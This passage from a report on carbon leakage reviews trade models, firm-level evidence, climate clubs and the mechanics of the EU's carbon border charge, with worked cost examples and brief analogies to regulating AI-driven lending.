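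Clausing and colleagues hold each plant's capacity fixed, so their model can't show companies building new mills abroad. In the model, countries outside the coalition have no carbon price and don't retaliate. Clausing and colleagues separately test whether these countries would gain by adopting the same carbon price. The countries would lose overall, but the border charge makes the loss smaller, because a government that taxes its own exporters keeps revenue that the EU would otherwise collect.

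### Leakage through lost exports

An import charge does not protect exporters. *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements* (Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues, 2024) finds that lost export sales account for most of the EU's leakage. The paper uses a model of 131 manufacturing industries to simulate a rise in the EU carbon price from $15 to $105 a tonne.

If trade had stayed as it was, world emissions would have fallen by 1.28%. Without any border measure they fell by only 0.85%, so about one tonne in three leaked. A tariff that kept imports at their earlier level brought the cut to 0.97%, recovering about 30% of the loss. The rest came from foreign producers taking over the EU's export markets. The EU's current charge raised the cut only to 0.87%, because it covers so few industries and no exports. This is compatible with the larger effect in the previous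 model, which included only two metals, both covered by the charge.

Campolmi and colleagues propose a different instrument, a leakage border adjustment. Officials would estimate how much a higher carbon price increases imports of each product, then set a tariff just large enough to cancel that increase. The calculation uses the EU's market share in each product, how important energy is in making it, and how strongly import demand and foreign supply respond to price. It doesn't require data on emissions at foreign plants, which would be an advantage for any rule about production methods that inspectors can't check abroad. The tariffs would average 1.3%, and export subsidies averaging 3.7% would offset the lost foreign sales.

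Extending the EU's carbon charge to every industry would cut world emissions more, by 1.43%, because it would push imports below their original level. But foreign exporters would bear much of the cost, up to $20 billion in China's case. The leakage adjustment with export subsidies would leave trading partners no worse off than before the carbon price rose. This assumes that these countries keep their own taxes and tariffs unchanged, which may be optimistic if the EU starts to subsidise exports.

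The one-in-three figure depends on how firms and buyers are assumed to respond to prices. With the other estimates the paper tries, the share that leaks ranges from about 18% to 41%. All of these figures refer to trade in manufactured goods and leave out leakage through cheaper fuel. The importance of exports may be specific to the EU. Kortum and Weisbach found that export rebates made little difference when the coalition was the whole OECD, perhaps because a group that large sells less to outsiders.

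### Climate clubs

A climate club, unlike a border adjustment, uses tariffs as a penalty to make other governments adopt their own carbon price. The economist William Nordhaus proposed one in 2015. In his plan, as described in *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024), members adopt a target carbon price and put tariffs on imports from countries that don't. Nordhaus fixes the target before countries decide whether to join. The tariff is uniform, so it would apply to a non-member's shirts as well as its steel. The plan depends on a large membership, and Iverson warns that a small club might provoke retaliatory tariffs because it has little trading power.

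*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) calculates the most that border taxes and climate clubs could achieve. Its model uses 2014 data for 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. If each government taxed carbon only according to the harm to its own people, world emissions would fall by 5.4%. If each also set the border taxes that served it best, they would fall by 6.6%. If governments cooperated fully and taxed carbon according to the harm to everyone, at about $156 a tonne, emissions would fall by 41%. Border taxes therefore achieve only 3.4% of the additional reduction that full cooperation would bring.

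The paper gives three reasons for this poor result:

- The simulated taxes use a national average for each industry, so a foreign firm gains nothing by cleaning up its own plant. The EU's charge may avoid this problem, because it uses data from individual plants where possible.
- Most emissions come from goods and services that never cross a border. Industries that trade little produce more than 80% of the emissions from production.
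- Border taxes lower world energy prices, which increases fuel use in countries such as Russia and Saudi Arabia.

The low figure is consistent with the meta-analyses. They measured how much of a coalition's own emissions cut is lost to leakage, while Farrokhi and Lashkaripour measured progress towards the best possible global cut. A border charge could stop half of the leakage from a small cut and still leave most of the world's emissions untouched.

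In their version of the club, a core group moves first and every other country then decides whether to join. Members adopt the target carbon tax, trade freely with each other and impose the trade taxes on outsiders that benefit themselves most. Outsiders retaliate in the same way but change none of their other policies. A low target achieves little even if everyone joins, while a high one drives away countries such as India and Indonesia. The chosen target is therefore the highest at which every country still prefers to join, so no country ends up paying the penalties.

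With the EU and the United States as founders, the highest workable target is $53 a tonne, and world emissions fall by 18.6%. If China is also a founder, the target rises to $89 and the cut to 28%, which is 68% of what the ideal tax would achieve. With the EU as the only founder, the club could achieve 33% of the ideal tax's cut. These results assume that the founders are committed and that leaving the club damages a country's reputation, with the damage growing with the size of the club.

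Iverson asks what a small group of countries could do without a global agreement. In a tiered club, first-tier countries choose their own carbon prices, and all others must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. In the model, the best first tier is the United States and the EU, and the fraction is 43%. If their average price were $100 a tonne, other countries would have to charge at least $43. This gives the United States and the EU a stronger reason to raise their own prices, because every dollar added to their average adds 43 cents to the price in the rest of the world.

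World emissions cuts then reach 32% of the efficient level, compared with 7% if every country acts alone. An ordinary club of the same two members would reach only 9% if no other country joined. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's club has the same two founders but reaches about 45% of the ideal cut, largely because every other country joins. The models differ in other ways, but the value of an ordinary club depends on how many countries join to avoid its tariffs.

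Iverson assumes that countries retaliate only above a threshold, which depends on the first tier's combined economic weight. The first tier sets the fraction as high as it can without starting a trade war. If the true threshold were lower than assumed, the second tier's carbon price would have to be lower too. China would not gain from helping to lead a tiered club, which counts against the idea that it might found a more ambitious one.

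### How far to trust the models

Simulations are better at ranking policies than at predicting how much leakage will occur. When Campolmi and colleagues changed their model's settings, the share of emissions that leaked more than doubled between the lowest and highest cases, but the policies stayed in the same order. Even so, a ranking that every model produces could be wrong if the models share a mistake. Branger and Quirion note that modellers compare their results with earlier work and can adjust their settings in response, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. They also cite a theoretical paper in which a border charge increases leakage because it moves foreign production out of export industries and into dirtier industries that serve the local market. None of the simulations they reviewed produced that result.

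Chen and colleagues cite a review that found the elasticities heavily constrain how much leakage a CGE model can produce. The elasticities come from past trade, so they may be a poor guide if carbon prices diverge much further than they have before. Anyone modelling a limit on AI autonomy would have even less evidence, since they would need to estimate how readily borrowers switch to a foreign lender whose software approves loans by itself.

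The club models also have to predict what governments will do. They represent each country as a single decision-maker that compares the national cost of a carbon price with the cost of tariffs. If voters resent foreign pressure, a real government might refuse to join a club that would benefit its country. It might also join a costly one to protect a single export industry.

A more basic omission in many models is relocated investment. They assume that capital can't move between countries, so they can't predict that a company will build its next plant abroad. Chen and colleagues report that studies of company records have found firms doing this.

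## What trade and company records show about carbon leakage

Ex post studies use records of what firms did after a carbon price took effect. Nobody can observe the same economy without the policy, so researchers usually compare firms or products the policy covers with similar ones it doesn't. Most of this work concerns the EU ETS, which began in 2005, and most of the early studies found no leakage.

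### The early null results

If carbon costs push production abroad, Europe should import more of the goods that have become more expensive to make at home. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) combined the EU ETS's administrative records with data on trade and each industry's inputs, and found no evidence of leakage. It measured trade in both money and embedded emissions, used four measures of policy strictness, and examined both net trade and trade between pairs of countries. Naegele and Zaklan's earlier preliminary results, for *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, put the cost of embedded carbon at from 0.1% to 50% of a product's price and showed no link between that cost and the growth of imports.

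Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, tracked the emissions of 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014. Of these companies, 261 owned plants in the EU ETS. Multinationals should be among the quickest companies to move production, because they already operate in several countries. The researchers calculated the share of each company's emissions that was released in Europe. If a company released 60 of its 100 tonnes in Europe and then moved 10 of those tonnes outside Europe, its European share would fall from 60% to 50%.

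They then compared the yearly change in this share between regulated and unregulated companies. Across all industries, the two groups differed by less than half a percentage point a year, too little to distinguish from zero. They also found no leakage among the manufacturers that the European Commission considers most at risk. Regulated companies even reduced their emissions outside Europe, possibly because they introduced cleaner technology in all their plants.

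These estimates rule out a leakage ratio above 14% within the companies. This is only limited reassurance, because 14% was also the average ratio in the simulations that Branger and Quirion reviewed, which count leakage between companies and through fuel prices as well. If a regulated steelmaker loses an order to an unrelated foreign rival, the rival's extra emissions don't appear in the steelmaker's accounts.

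The emissions figures came from companies' own reports to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects them for investors. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues checked the European figures against officially verified emissions and found a close match, with a correlation of 0.88. They had no similar check for emissions outside Europe, where any leakage would show up.

### Why so little leakage appeared

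The most common explanation is that the policy was weak. Permits cost about €10 per tonne of CO2 on average in the years that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied. At that price, the steel mill's carbon cost falls from €160 per tonne of steel to €20, or to €5 if it gets three-quarters of its permits free. Real firms often had even more protection, because the permit price fell to zero in 2007 and governments still gave away about 90% of permits in the system's second phase.

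Joltreau and Sommerfeld, in *Why Does Emissions Trading Under the EU ETS not Affect Firms' Competitiveness?*, survey why firms suffered so little. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the survey, governments issued too many permits, firms could pass some of the cost on to customers, and energy was a fairly small share of their costs. Other researchers attribute the changes in trade during those years mainly to the recession, shifts in demand and electricity prices, any of which could have hidden a small effect of carbon costs.

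Moving heavy industry is also expensive. *Carbon Leakage through Supply Chain Adjustments* (Wang, 2025) cites research by Ederington, Levinson and Minier on how high transport costs, large investments in plant, and the advantages of being near related firms keep polluting industries in place.

If low carbon prices and free permits prevented leakage, leakage should grow as the EU raises the price and withdraws the permits. If freight costs and the difficulty of moving furnaces prevented it instead, steelmakers might stay even under a strict rule, but software firms, which face neither obstacle, might leave.

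### French manufacturers and their foreign suppliers

A carbon price can cause leakage through firms that it doesn't regulate. Suppose a French machine maker outside the EU ETS switches from German to Turkish steel. Emissions fall at the German mill and rise at the Turkish one, although no company has moved a plant. *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025) looked for such switches in French customs records from 2000 to 2019.

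The study counted a product as regulated if the EU ETS covers its production or the EU's border charge covers its import. It compared French manufacturers' imports of regulated inputs from countries outside the EU ETS with their imports of unregulated inputs from the same countries. If China had just become a cheaper supplier of everything, both would have grown. By 2019, regulated inputs had gained 14% relative to unregulated ones. French manufacturers imported 29.7% of their regulated inputs from outside the EU before the EU ETS, so a 14% gain raises that share to 34%.

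The 34% is therefore the sum of the starting share and the estimated effect, not a share observed directly in customs records. The starting share also gives more weight to firms that import more. In a simple average, the share starts at 8.7% and rises by only 1.3 percentage points. Part of the increase came from new supply relationships. The probability that a firm bought a given regulated input from a given country outside the system rose from 10.5% to 14%.

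The effect comes from firms outside the EU ETS. Regulated firms, if anything, became less likely to import regulated inputs from outside the system after 2013. The effect also does not come mainly from companies with subsidiaries in the supplying countries. This helps reconcile the French results with the earlier null result for multinationals, since Dechezleprêtre and colleagues would not have detected a manufacturer changing its steel supplier.

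It is less clear when the leakage began. Coster and colleagues describe it as significant from 2013, when auctions became the default way of issuing permits. But their year-by-year estimates for import shares are already distinguishable from zero in the second phase, which they date from 2009 to 2012. Coster and colleagues suggest that firms expected the rules to tighten. Finding a new supplier takes time and money, so a firm may switch before its current supplier becomes expensive.

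The increase remained when the researchers left out any single supplying country, including China. Controlling for trends in each importing industry roughly halved the estimates but didn't eliminate them. The researchers measured import shares in euros and counted oil products and other fuels as regulated, so a change in fuel prices could have moved the shares without any change of supplier. Fuel prices are less likely to explain the rise in new supply relationships.

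Wang found a smaller and shorter-lived shift. She used sudden movements in carbon prices around EU policy announcements to separate the effect of policy from that of the wider economy. After a surprise tightening, the share of carbon-intensive inputs that 29 European countries bought from eight large emerging economies rose by about 0.2 percentage points over two years and then returned to normal. The response was stronger in the smaller European economies. The effect of a single surprise may fade while that of a steadily tightening rule persists, which could explain why the French effect lasted. But Wang also found similar responses in industries with high and low carbon intensity, which casts some doubt on carbon costs as the cause.

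### What a border charge might have changed

Coster and colleagues also modelled French manufacturers' purchases, using data from 2004, before the EU ETS began. In the model, a firm pays a fixed cost to start buying from a country and then buys each input wherever it is cheapest. They simulated a carbon price of €100 a tonne on regulated inputs from EU ETS countries, and then added an equal charge on imports. The table gives emissions in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

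| Change from no carbon price | Carbon price alone | With a border charge |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from French inputs | −0.32 | +0.75 |
| Emissions from inputs made elsewhere in the EU ETS | −2.19 | −1.88 |
| Emissions from inputs made outside it | +1.83 | −3.83 |
| Total emissions from inputs | −0.67 (−0.42%) | −4.97 (−3.07%) |
| Price of French manufactured goods | +0.87% | +1.42% |

With the carbon price alone, emissions in the model fall by 2.51 million tonnes inside the system and rise by 1.83 million outside it, which implies a leakage ratio of about 73%. The ratio is so high largely because emissions in the model change only when firms buy different inputs. Real steelmakers can also cut their emissions per tonne of steel, which is much of the purpose of a carbon price. Because the model leaves out those cuts, the 0.42% is not an estimate of what the EU ETS achieved. The omission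 is also part of the reason the border charge makes the policy seven times as effective in the model.

The border charge reverses the leakage. French firms buy less from Russia and China and more from producers at home. The most productive 1% of firms adjust most, because they already bought more of their regulated inputs from outside the system. In the model, both policies leave households slightly worse off, even when the government returns the revenue to them, because higher prices outweigh the benefit of lower emissions.

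The model covers one country, holds total spending on manufactured goods fixed and doesn't calculate how trade and production change in the rest of the world. It therefore can't show what happens to the Russian steel that French firms stop buying, which might simply go to another customer. The model also assumes that countries don't trade finished goods. If they do, a border charge on steel doesn't protect firms that turn the steel into machines, because buyers can switch to foreign products made with untaxed materials. In a rough calculation that allows for this trade, Coster and colleagues find that spending on French manufactured goods could fall by about 2.8% under the combined policy.

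### Investment, electricity and goods trade

Chen and colleagues also reviewed ex post studies of carbon markets around the world. They excluded studies with a medium or high risk of bias and pooled the remaining results in four groups. For international trade, 13 estimates from three studies gave an average effect close to zero. The exception was *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (Wang and Kuusi, 2024), which found that the EU ETS had raised the carbon content of EU imports and lowered that of its exports. The pooled effect was also close to zero for transfers of emissions within companies, but results differed between studies. Companies in China's regional carbon markets shifted emissions to sister firms that the markets didn't cover, while companies in two Japanese schemes cut emissions even at their unregulated sites.

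Electricity is easy to move, which is why simulated leakage from California's carbon market was so high. Records from a similar market in several north-eastern US states show that utilities there replaced some local coal power with electricity from gas plants in neighbouring states. Chen and colleagues also found a small but statistically significant increase in coal-fired generation outside the regulated areas. Their estimate for other generation was larger but much less certain. Total emissions can still fall when gas plants elsewhere replace local coal plants, because gas plants emit less.

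The clearest evidence of leakage concerns investment. Across 25 estimates from four studies, carbon markets led firms to invest more in places without them. Chinese firms set up subsidiaries in unregulated regions at home and abroad within about three years, although permits cost only about $5 a tonne. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that Borghesi and co-authors found the EU ETS slightly increased the number of new foreign subsidiaries of Italian firms and had a larger effect on production in foreign subsidiaries. Koch and Basse Mama found that the scheme encouraged investment abroad mainly among a small group of German firms that used less capital and could move more easily. A company that runs AI software on rented servers might be more like these firms than like a steelmaker.

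Some of these studies count subsidiaries or investments and don't measure emissions. They show that firms respond to carbon prices, but not how much of the environmental benefit is lost, because a new subsidiary may serve a growing foreign market without replacing any production at home.

The most pessimistic result comes from Böning, Di Nino and Folger (2023), *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*, which found that emissions in regulated industries fell inside the EU but rose by more in the same industries elsewhere. They interpret this as leakage, but heavy industry in countries such as China was growing for many other reasons. The EU produces less than 8% of world emissions, so even modest growth elsewhere can exceed its industries' cuts. The comparison is better evidence that the EU ETS reduced European emissions than that it increased foreign ones.

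### Larger price differences and small economies

Carbon prices were so low for so long that Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, turned to energy prices. Energy taxes raise the cost of burning fuel much as a carbon price does, and they have varied far more between countries and industries. Misch and Wingender used data on 21 sectors in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015 and removed changes that affected a whole country or a whole sector at once. They estimated that a 1% rise in energy prices cuts a sector's emissions by about 0.52% and the carbon embedded in its exports by 0.32%. The carbon embedded in imports hardly changed. They then calculated:

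leakage ratio = (fall in carbon exports + rise in carbon imports) ÷ fall in home emissions

In Austria, a 1% rise would cut home emissions by about 170,000 tonnes. Carbon exports would fall by 60,000 tonnes and carbon imports would rise by 5,000, which together equal 38% of the cut in home emissions. This ratio is only 7% for the United States, because it exports much less carbon relative to its emissions. The average across countries is 25%, although it is 15% in another set of their estimates.

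The finding that small, open economies leak more depends partly on the method. Misch and Wingender didn't have enough data to estimate a separate response for each country, so they applied the same percentage responses to all. The differences between countries therefore come from how much carbon each one trades and emits. Misch and Wingender also assume that foreign consumption doesn't change, so foreign producers replace all the carbon that a country stops exporting.

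Austria's 38% would be too high for an EU-wide policy, because some of the lost production would go to Germany and other countries with the same rule. Misch and Wingender put the leakage ratio for 14 EU countries and the UK, treated as a single economy, at 15%. This fits the simulations, in which larger coalitions had less leakage.

### Effects on firms' performance

Competitiveness loss is separate from leakage, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Does pricing carbon mitigate climate change?* (Colmer, Martin, Muûls and Wagner, 2025) compares French manufacturers in the EU ETS with unregulated ones. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of the study, regulated firms cut emissions by 8% to 12% in the scheme's second phase without reducing employment or value added (sales minus the cost of purchased inputs). Wang reports that the study found no outsourcing to unregulated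 markets. Colmer and his co-authors attribute the result to innovation by the regulated firms. Selling spare free permits may have made this adjustment easier.

Share prices suggest the opposite. *Climate policy is costly for firms* (Shi, Zhang and Meinerding, 2026), a research brief from Germany's central bank, examined trading around 13 December 2022, when the EU's legislative bodies agreed to introduce the CBAM. Listed European firms with suppliers in affected industries outside the EU lost 1.3 percentage points of their value relative to firms without such suppliers, a combined loss of more than €1 billion. Share prices of firms that received free permits also fell by about one percentage point, although the EU had not yet agreed on withdrawing those permits.

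Shi and colleagues conclude that EU carbon pricing has begun to cost firms money, but their main result concerns a different group of firms from the one Colmer and his co-authors studied in France. The firms that lost value were mostly customers of foreign producers, and investors expected them to pay part of the new charge. A border measure should have this effect if it removes the advantage of buying untaxed imports. The fall in value therefore doesn't show that European steelmakers were losing sales to foreign rivals. It also reflects what investors expected before any importer had paid, while Colmer and his co-authors measured actual output and jobs under an older system that cost firms less.

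Two other kinds of evidence suggest that costs were a concern earlier. Böning and colleagues found that as emissions per euro of production rose, output fell more sharply in the EU than elsewhere, especially among subsidiaries of multinationals. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues describe a survey of about 800 manufacturers in six EU countries, in which regulated firms were more likely than others to say that future carbon pricing might make them shrink their European operations. But managers have an obvious reason to say this when governments are deciding which firms get free permits.

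### Was leakage small because the rule was weak?

If weak rules and free permits explain the early null results, leakage should have grown as the EU ETS became stricter. The French data fit this pattern less clearly under stricter statistical controls. In Coster and colleagues' basic estimates, imports of regulated inputs from outside the system rose by about 4% relative to unregulated ones in the first phase, 11% in the second and 17% in the third. With their strictest controls, the increases were about 8%, 12% and 13%, so most of the change came before 2013, when permits were cheap and firms received most of them free. Firms could have been anticipating stricter rules, but some other change in the trade of regulated goods could also explain the early increase.

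Misch and Wingender's results give the explanation more support, because they found leakage when they studied larger cost differences. The strongest evidence against it comes from China, where firms moved investment to other provinces in response to a carbon price of about $5. Chen and colleagues suggest that firms in economies that use energy inefficiently may react more to a carbon price. Moving to another province is probably also easier than moving to another country.

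Both cases fit the theory that firms move only when the saving exceeds the cost of moving. In this account, European manufacturers stayed because they had little to save, while some Chinese firms left because moving was cheap. This explanation is plausible but hard to refute, since almost any result fits some combination of savings and moving costs. The null results do not show that industry would stay under a strict rule, or how much of it would leave.

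Leakage may not rise steadily with the carbon price. In Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' theoretical model, a low price causes a little leakage because new technology isn't worth the investment. A higher price leads companies to develop cleaner methods and use them in their foreign plants, which can reduce emissions abroad. At a still higher price, so much production leaves Europe that companies have less reason to invest in those methods, and leakage returns.

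A better test would compare plants that make the same product and face similar freight costs but receive different shares of their permits free. If the industry stayed because free permits weakened the rule, plants that receive a smaller share free should lose more sales and attract less new investment. If the two groups did equally well at a high carbon price, free permits could not explain why the industry stayed.

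The border charge doesn't protect EU exports, so they will provide another test of the explanation as free permits disappear. The explanation will have failed if carbon prices stay high and exporters of steel or aluminium still keep their foreign customers and replace their old plants with new ones in Europe. The result won't be known for years, because existing furnaces have to wear out first.

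## The EU's carbon border charge in operation

Importers have owed the EU's carbon border charge on goods arriving since 1 January 2026, but none has paid it yet. The EU will start selling the certificates used to pay it on 1 February 2027, according to Silva (2026), *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. Importers must hand in the first certificates by the end of September 2027. The rules are already detailed enough to calculate the charge on a shipment, and some exporters and foreign governments reacted before any money was due.

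### How an importer pays

CBAM covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Under a 2025 amendment described in EUROMETAL's *EU adopts CBAM amendment introducing 50-mt exemption and simplified reporting*, a company owes nothing if it imports no more than 50 tonnes a year of metals, fertilisers and cement combined. According to the European Parliament's press release *CBAM*, this exempts 90% of importers. The remaining 10% account for 99% of the emissions from iron, steel, aluminium and cement imports, because a few large firms import nearly all the material.

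A company above the threshold needs permission from a national authority to import these goods, which makes it an "authorised declarant". Each year it declares how much it imported in the previous year and the emissions embedded in those goods, then surrenders one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide it has to pay for. Unlike with EU ETS permits, the EU sells as many certificates as importers need, and importers can't trade them. EPA's *CBAM Certificates*, a guide from Ireland's environmental regulator, explains that declarants may ask to sell back leftover certificates until 31 October of the year in which they surrender the rest. Every 1 July, the Commission cancels any certificates that importers bought two calendar years earlier and still hold, so importers can't stockpile cheap ones for long.

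The price of a CBAM certificate follows the EU's own carbon market. According to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*, the Commission averages permit auction prices quarterly for 2026 imports and weekly from 2027. It published the price for the first quarter of 2026, €75.36 a tonne, on 7 April, so a trader who agreed to buy Turkish steel in January had to guess the cost. S&P Global's *Brussels confirms first CBAM certificate price for Q1 2026 at Eur75.36/mtCO2e* (2026) reports that permit prices fell by almost €30 during that quarter, after several member states called for a weaker EU ETS. A border charge linked to a domestic carbon price falls with it, whatever the reason. The market had steadied by the end of June, when a private index in Carew (2026), *CBAM Certificate Index ends second quarter at €75.28 per tCO2e*, was almost equal to the official first-quarter price.

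### What a tonne of steel owes

EU steelmakers still receive most of their permits free, so charging importers for every tonne of emissions would treat them worse than their EU competitors. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) therefore subtracts an amount that mirrors the free permits. For each tonne of a simple good:

certificates owed = embedded emissions − (CBAM factor × correction factor × benchmark)

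The benchmark is the emissions per tonne of product that the EU uses to calculate free permits, and it is based on relatively clean plants. The CBAM factor is the share of the benchmark still covered by free permits, which is 97.5% in 2026. The correction factor scales down free permits when EU plants together qualify for more than the EU has available. For goods made from other covered goods, such as tubes made from steel coil, the deduction also includes an amount for each input.

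Suppose a tonne of steel has 2.0 tonnes of embedded emissions, the benchmark is 1.4 and the correction factor is 1. The deduction is 0.975 × 1.4 = 1.365, which leaves 0.635 certificates to buy. At €75.36 each, they cost about €48. If the correction factor were 0.95, the charge would be €53.

*CBAM Free Allocation Adjustment in 2026*, a guide by the consultancy Greensutra, gives the schedule for removing the deduction. The table applies that schedule to this steel and to steel from a mill whose emissions equal the benchmark, with the certificate price held at €75.36.

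| Year of import | Share of benchmark deducted | Charge at 2.0 tonnes of emissions | Charge at 1.4 tonnes of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | €48 | €3 |
| 2027 | 95% | €50 | €5 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | €96 | €51 |
| 2033 | 14% | €136 | €91 |
| 2034 | 0% | €151 | €106 |

In its first years, the charge falls mostly on emissions above the benchmark. A mill at the benchmark pays almost nothing until free permits shrink. But the incentive to cut emissions is already close to its full size, because each tenth of a tonne that a mill above the benchmark cuts saves it about €7.50 in 2026, the same as in 2034.

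The schedule may change. In July 2026 the Commission proposed revising the EU ETS, and Peter Liese, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the subject, drafted his own version in September. *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026), a paper from the climate think tank Sandbag, reports that both versions would increase free allocation. If the increase extends to goods under CBAM, the charge on imports should fall.

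Importers may also subtract a carbon price that the producer has paid at home. The Commission settled the details only in November 2026. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) lists China, India, South Korea, Turkey and the UK among the countries whose systems qualify. The deduction counts only what the producer actually paid, after free permits and refunds, and an independent certifier must confirm the amount. Suppose a foreign mill emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, permits there cost €15 per tonne emitted, and the government gives the mill half of them free. The mill pays €15 per tonne of steel, so the importer's charge falls from €48 to €33. The combined cost is still €48, but €15 of it now goes to the exporting country's government.

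### Emissions that officials can't see

An importer can declare a plant's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has confirmed them. Otherwise it must use a default value, which the Commission sets for each product and country of origin. National Law Review notes that these values include a mark-up that rises over time, to allow for plants dirtier than their national average. The Luxembourg government's *CBAM certificates and price* adds that the mark-up is meant to encourage importers to use actual emissions data.

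Without a mark-up, importers would declare real data for clean plants and use the default for dirty ones. Suppose the national average is 2.5 tonnes, a 10% mark-up raises the default to 2.75, and the benchmark stays at 1.4. Using the default costs €104 per tonne of steel. A plant that emits 2.0 tonnes can save its customer €57 by having its emissions verified. The customer of a plant that emits 3.2 tonnes would owe €138 on real data, so it uses the default and saves €34. A larger mark-up would reduce that saving, but it would also overcharge imports from clean plants too small to afford verification.

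CBAM currently counts only direct emissions from steelmaking, not those of the power station that supplies the mill. Even accurate figures therefore understate the emissions of steel made by melting scrap with coal-fired electricity.

The choice of benchmark can also decide who pays. Some mills use natural gas to turn ore into iron, then make steel from the iron. This emits less than using a coal-fired blast furnace but more than melting scrap. The Commission found that, under the ordinary benchmark for iron, the deduction for gas-based steel would have exceeded its emissions, so its importers would have owed nothing for several years while importers of cleaner scrap-based steel paid. The Commission had to write a separate benchmark for the gas process to correct this.

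In December 2025 the Commission proposed tighter checks. It asked for the power to demand more evidence when declared emissions look unreliable, and to impose the country's default value if the evidence doesn't hold up, according to Europalov's *(Forslag) Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) …/… opprettelse av det midlertidige dekarboniseringsfondet*, a Norwegian summary of the package. Officials can rely partly on chemistry to spot a false declaration, because a blast furnace needs a minimum amount of coal to make iron. An official checking whether a foreign lender's staff had really reviewed its AI's decisions would have no comparable minimum to use.

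### Clean steel for Europe, dirty steel for everyone else

An exporter can also lower the charge honestly without cutting any emissions, a practice called resource shuffling. Suppose a company has two mills, one emitting 1.2 tonnes per tonne of steel and the other 2.8, and has been supplying its European customers equally from both. In 2026, there is no charge on steel from the cleaner mill, because its emissions are below the 1.365-tonne deduction, while the charge on steel from the dirtier mill is €108 a tonne. The company can avoid the charge by supplying Europe entirely from the cleaner mill and selling the dirtier steel elsewhere, with no change in its total emissions.

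Many exporters have plenty of room for shuffling. Fischer and Mehling (2026), in *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM*, cite an estimate that exports to the EU commonly make up only 1% to 6% of a country's output of the goods concerned. If even a tenth of a country's steel is clean, that could cover all its sales to Europe. Shuffling becomes harder as more countries charge for carbon, because there are fewer places to sell dirty steel without a charge. It also becomes less useful if Europe wants more clean steel than existing mills can supply, since buyers would then have to pay enough to get new mills built.

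The best early evidence on whether exporters are adjusting comes from India, one of the EU's leading steel suppliers. From October 2023 to December 2025, the EU collected emissions reports from importers without charging them. *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India...* (Vriz, Taschini and colleagues, 2026) linked Indian steelmakers' shipment records from this period to independent estimates of their plants' emissions. High-emission firms significantly reduced both the quantity and the revenue of their EU sales, while low-emission firms kept their exports steady.

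The losses fell on the dirtier Indian firms, a pattern that country averages would have hidden. For the same mix of products, Indian steel has roughly twice the direct emissions of EU steel, and the ratio rises to 2.6 to 2.7 in India's three most important product categories. Those figures alone suggest that all Indian exporters were in trouble. Using independent estimates was also sensible, because a steelmaker has a reason to understate its emissions in reports to European customers.

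Vriz and colleagues consider the changes consistent with what the EU intended, which is fair for European purchases. But exports to the EU can fall without emissions falling. A high-emission firm that found other customers would have polluted as much as before, and the shuffling would have been between companies instead of within one. The timing also makes the cause harder to identify. No one owed a carbon charge on these shipments, so the firms or their customers were either preparing for 2026 or avoiding the trouble of reporting. Changes in demand for the particular products that dirtier mills make could also have contributed.

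Producers can also avoid the charge by using scrap. Offcuts from a factory that works with new aluminium count as scrap, and until now the charge on metal made from scrap has not covered the emissions from making the original metal. A producer could therefore melt down nearly new aluminium and sell it to Europe as almost carbon-free. EY, the accounting firm, lists the inclusion of such "pre-consumer" scrap among the December 2025 proposals, along with better tracing of goods. In December 2026 the EU's legislators agreed on stronger powers against shuffling, but tracing won't stop the company with two mills from sending its clean steel to Europe. To prevent that, the EU would have to charge the company for its average emissions, and the company would then gain less from cleaning up either mill.

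### Finished goods

CBAM at first covered steel but few products made from it, so European manufacturers had to compete with foreign rivals whose steel carried no carbon charge. Once free allocation ends, the four tonnes of steel in a European-built machine will carry about €600 of carbon costs, at the carbon price and emissions in the example. If that cost drives the machine maker out of business, its European steel supplier also loses a customer.

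In December 2025, the European Commission's *amending Regulation (EU) 2023/956 as regards the extension of its scope* (2025) proposed extending the charge to about 180 more products made largely of steel or aluminium. The Council, which represents member governments, and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on a longer list on 1 December 2026. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the charge would apply to the 417 products on this list from 1 January 2028. Both institutions still have to adopt the agreement formally.

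EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) sets out three tests for the list:

- Carbon costs must make up at least 5% of the product's total cost.
- Imports must supply at least 10% of the EU market for it.
- Making it must cause at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

The €600 of carbon costs would be 6% of the cost of a €10,000 machine and 0.6% of a €100,000 one, so only the cheaper machine would pass the first test. This cutoff is reasonable, because €600 is unlikely to determine who sells the expensive machine. The extension would still more than double the annual value of imports under CBAM, from €111 billion to €265 billion.

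The extension also moves the problem further along the supply chain. A European firm that buys a newly listed part will pay more for it, while a foreign competitor can ship an unlisted product containing the same part. *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (Silva, 2026) reports that groups representing makers of cars, car parts, farm machinery and municipal equipment asked for a slower start. They warned that importers of products with many components won't be able to get verified emissions data from every supplier and will have to rely on default values that overstate actual emissions. European steelmakers and steel distributors had pushed for the extension.

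### Exports and the power to suspend the charge

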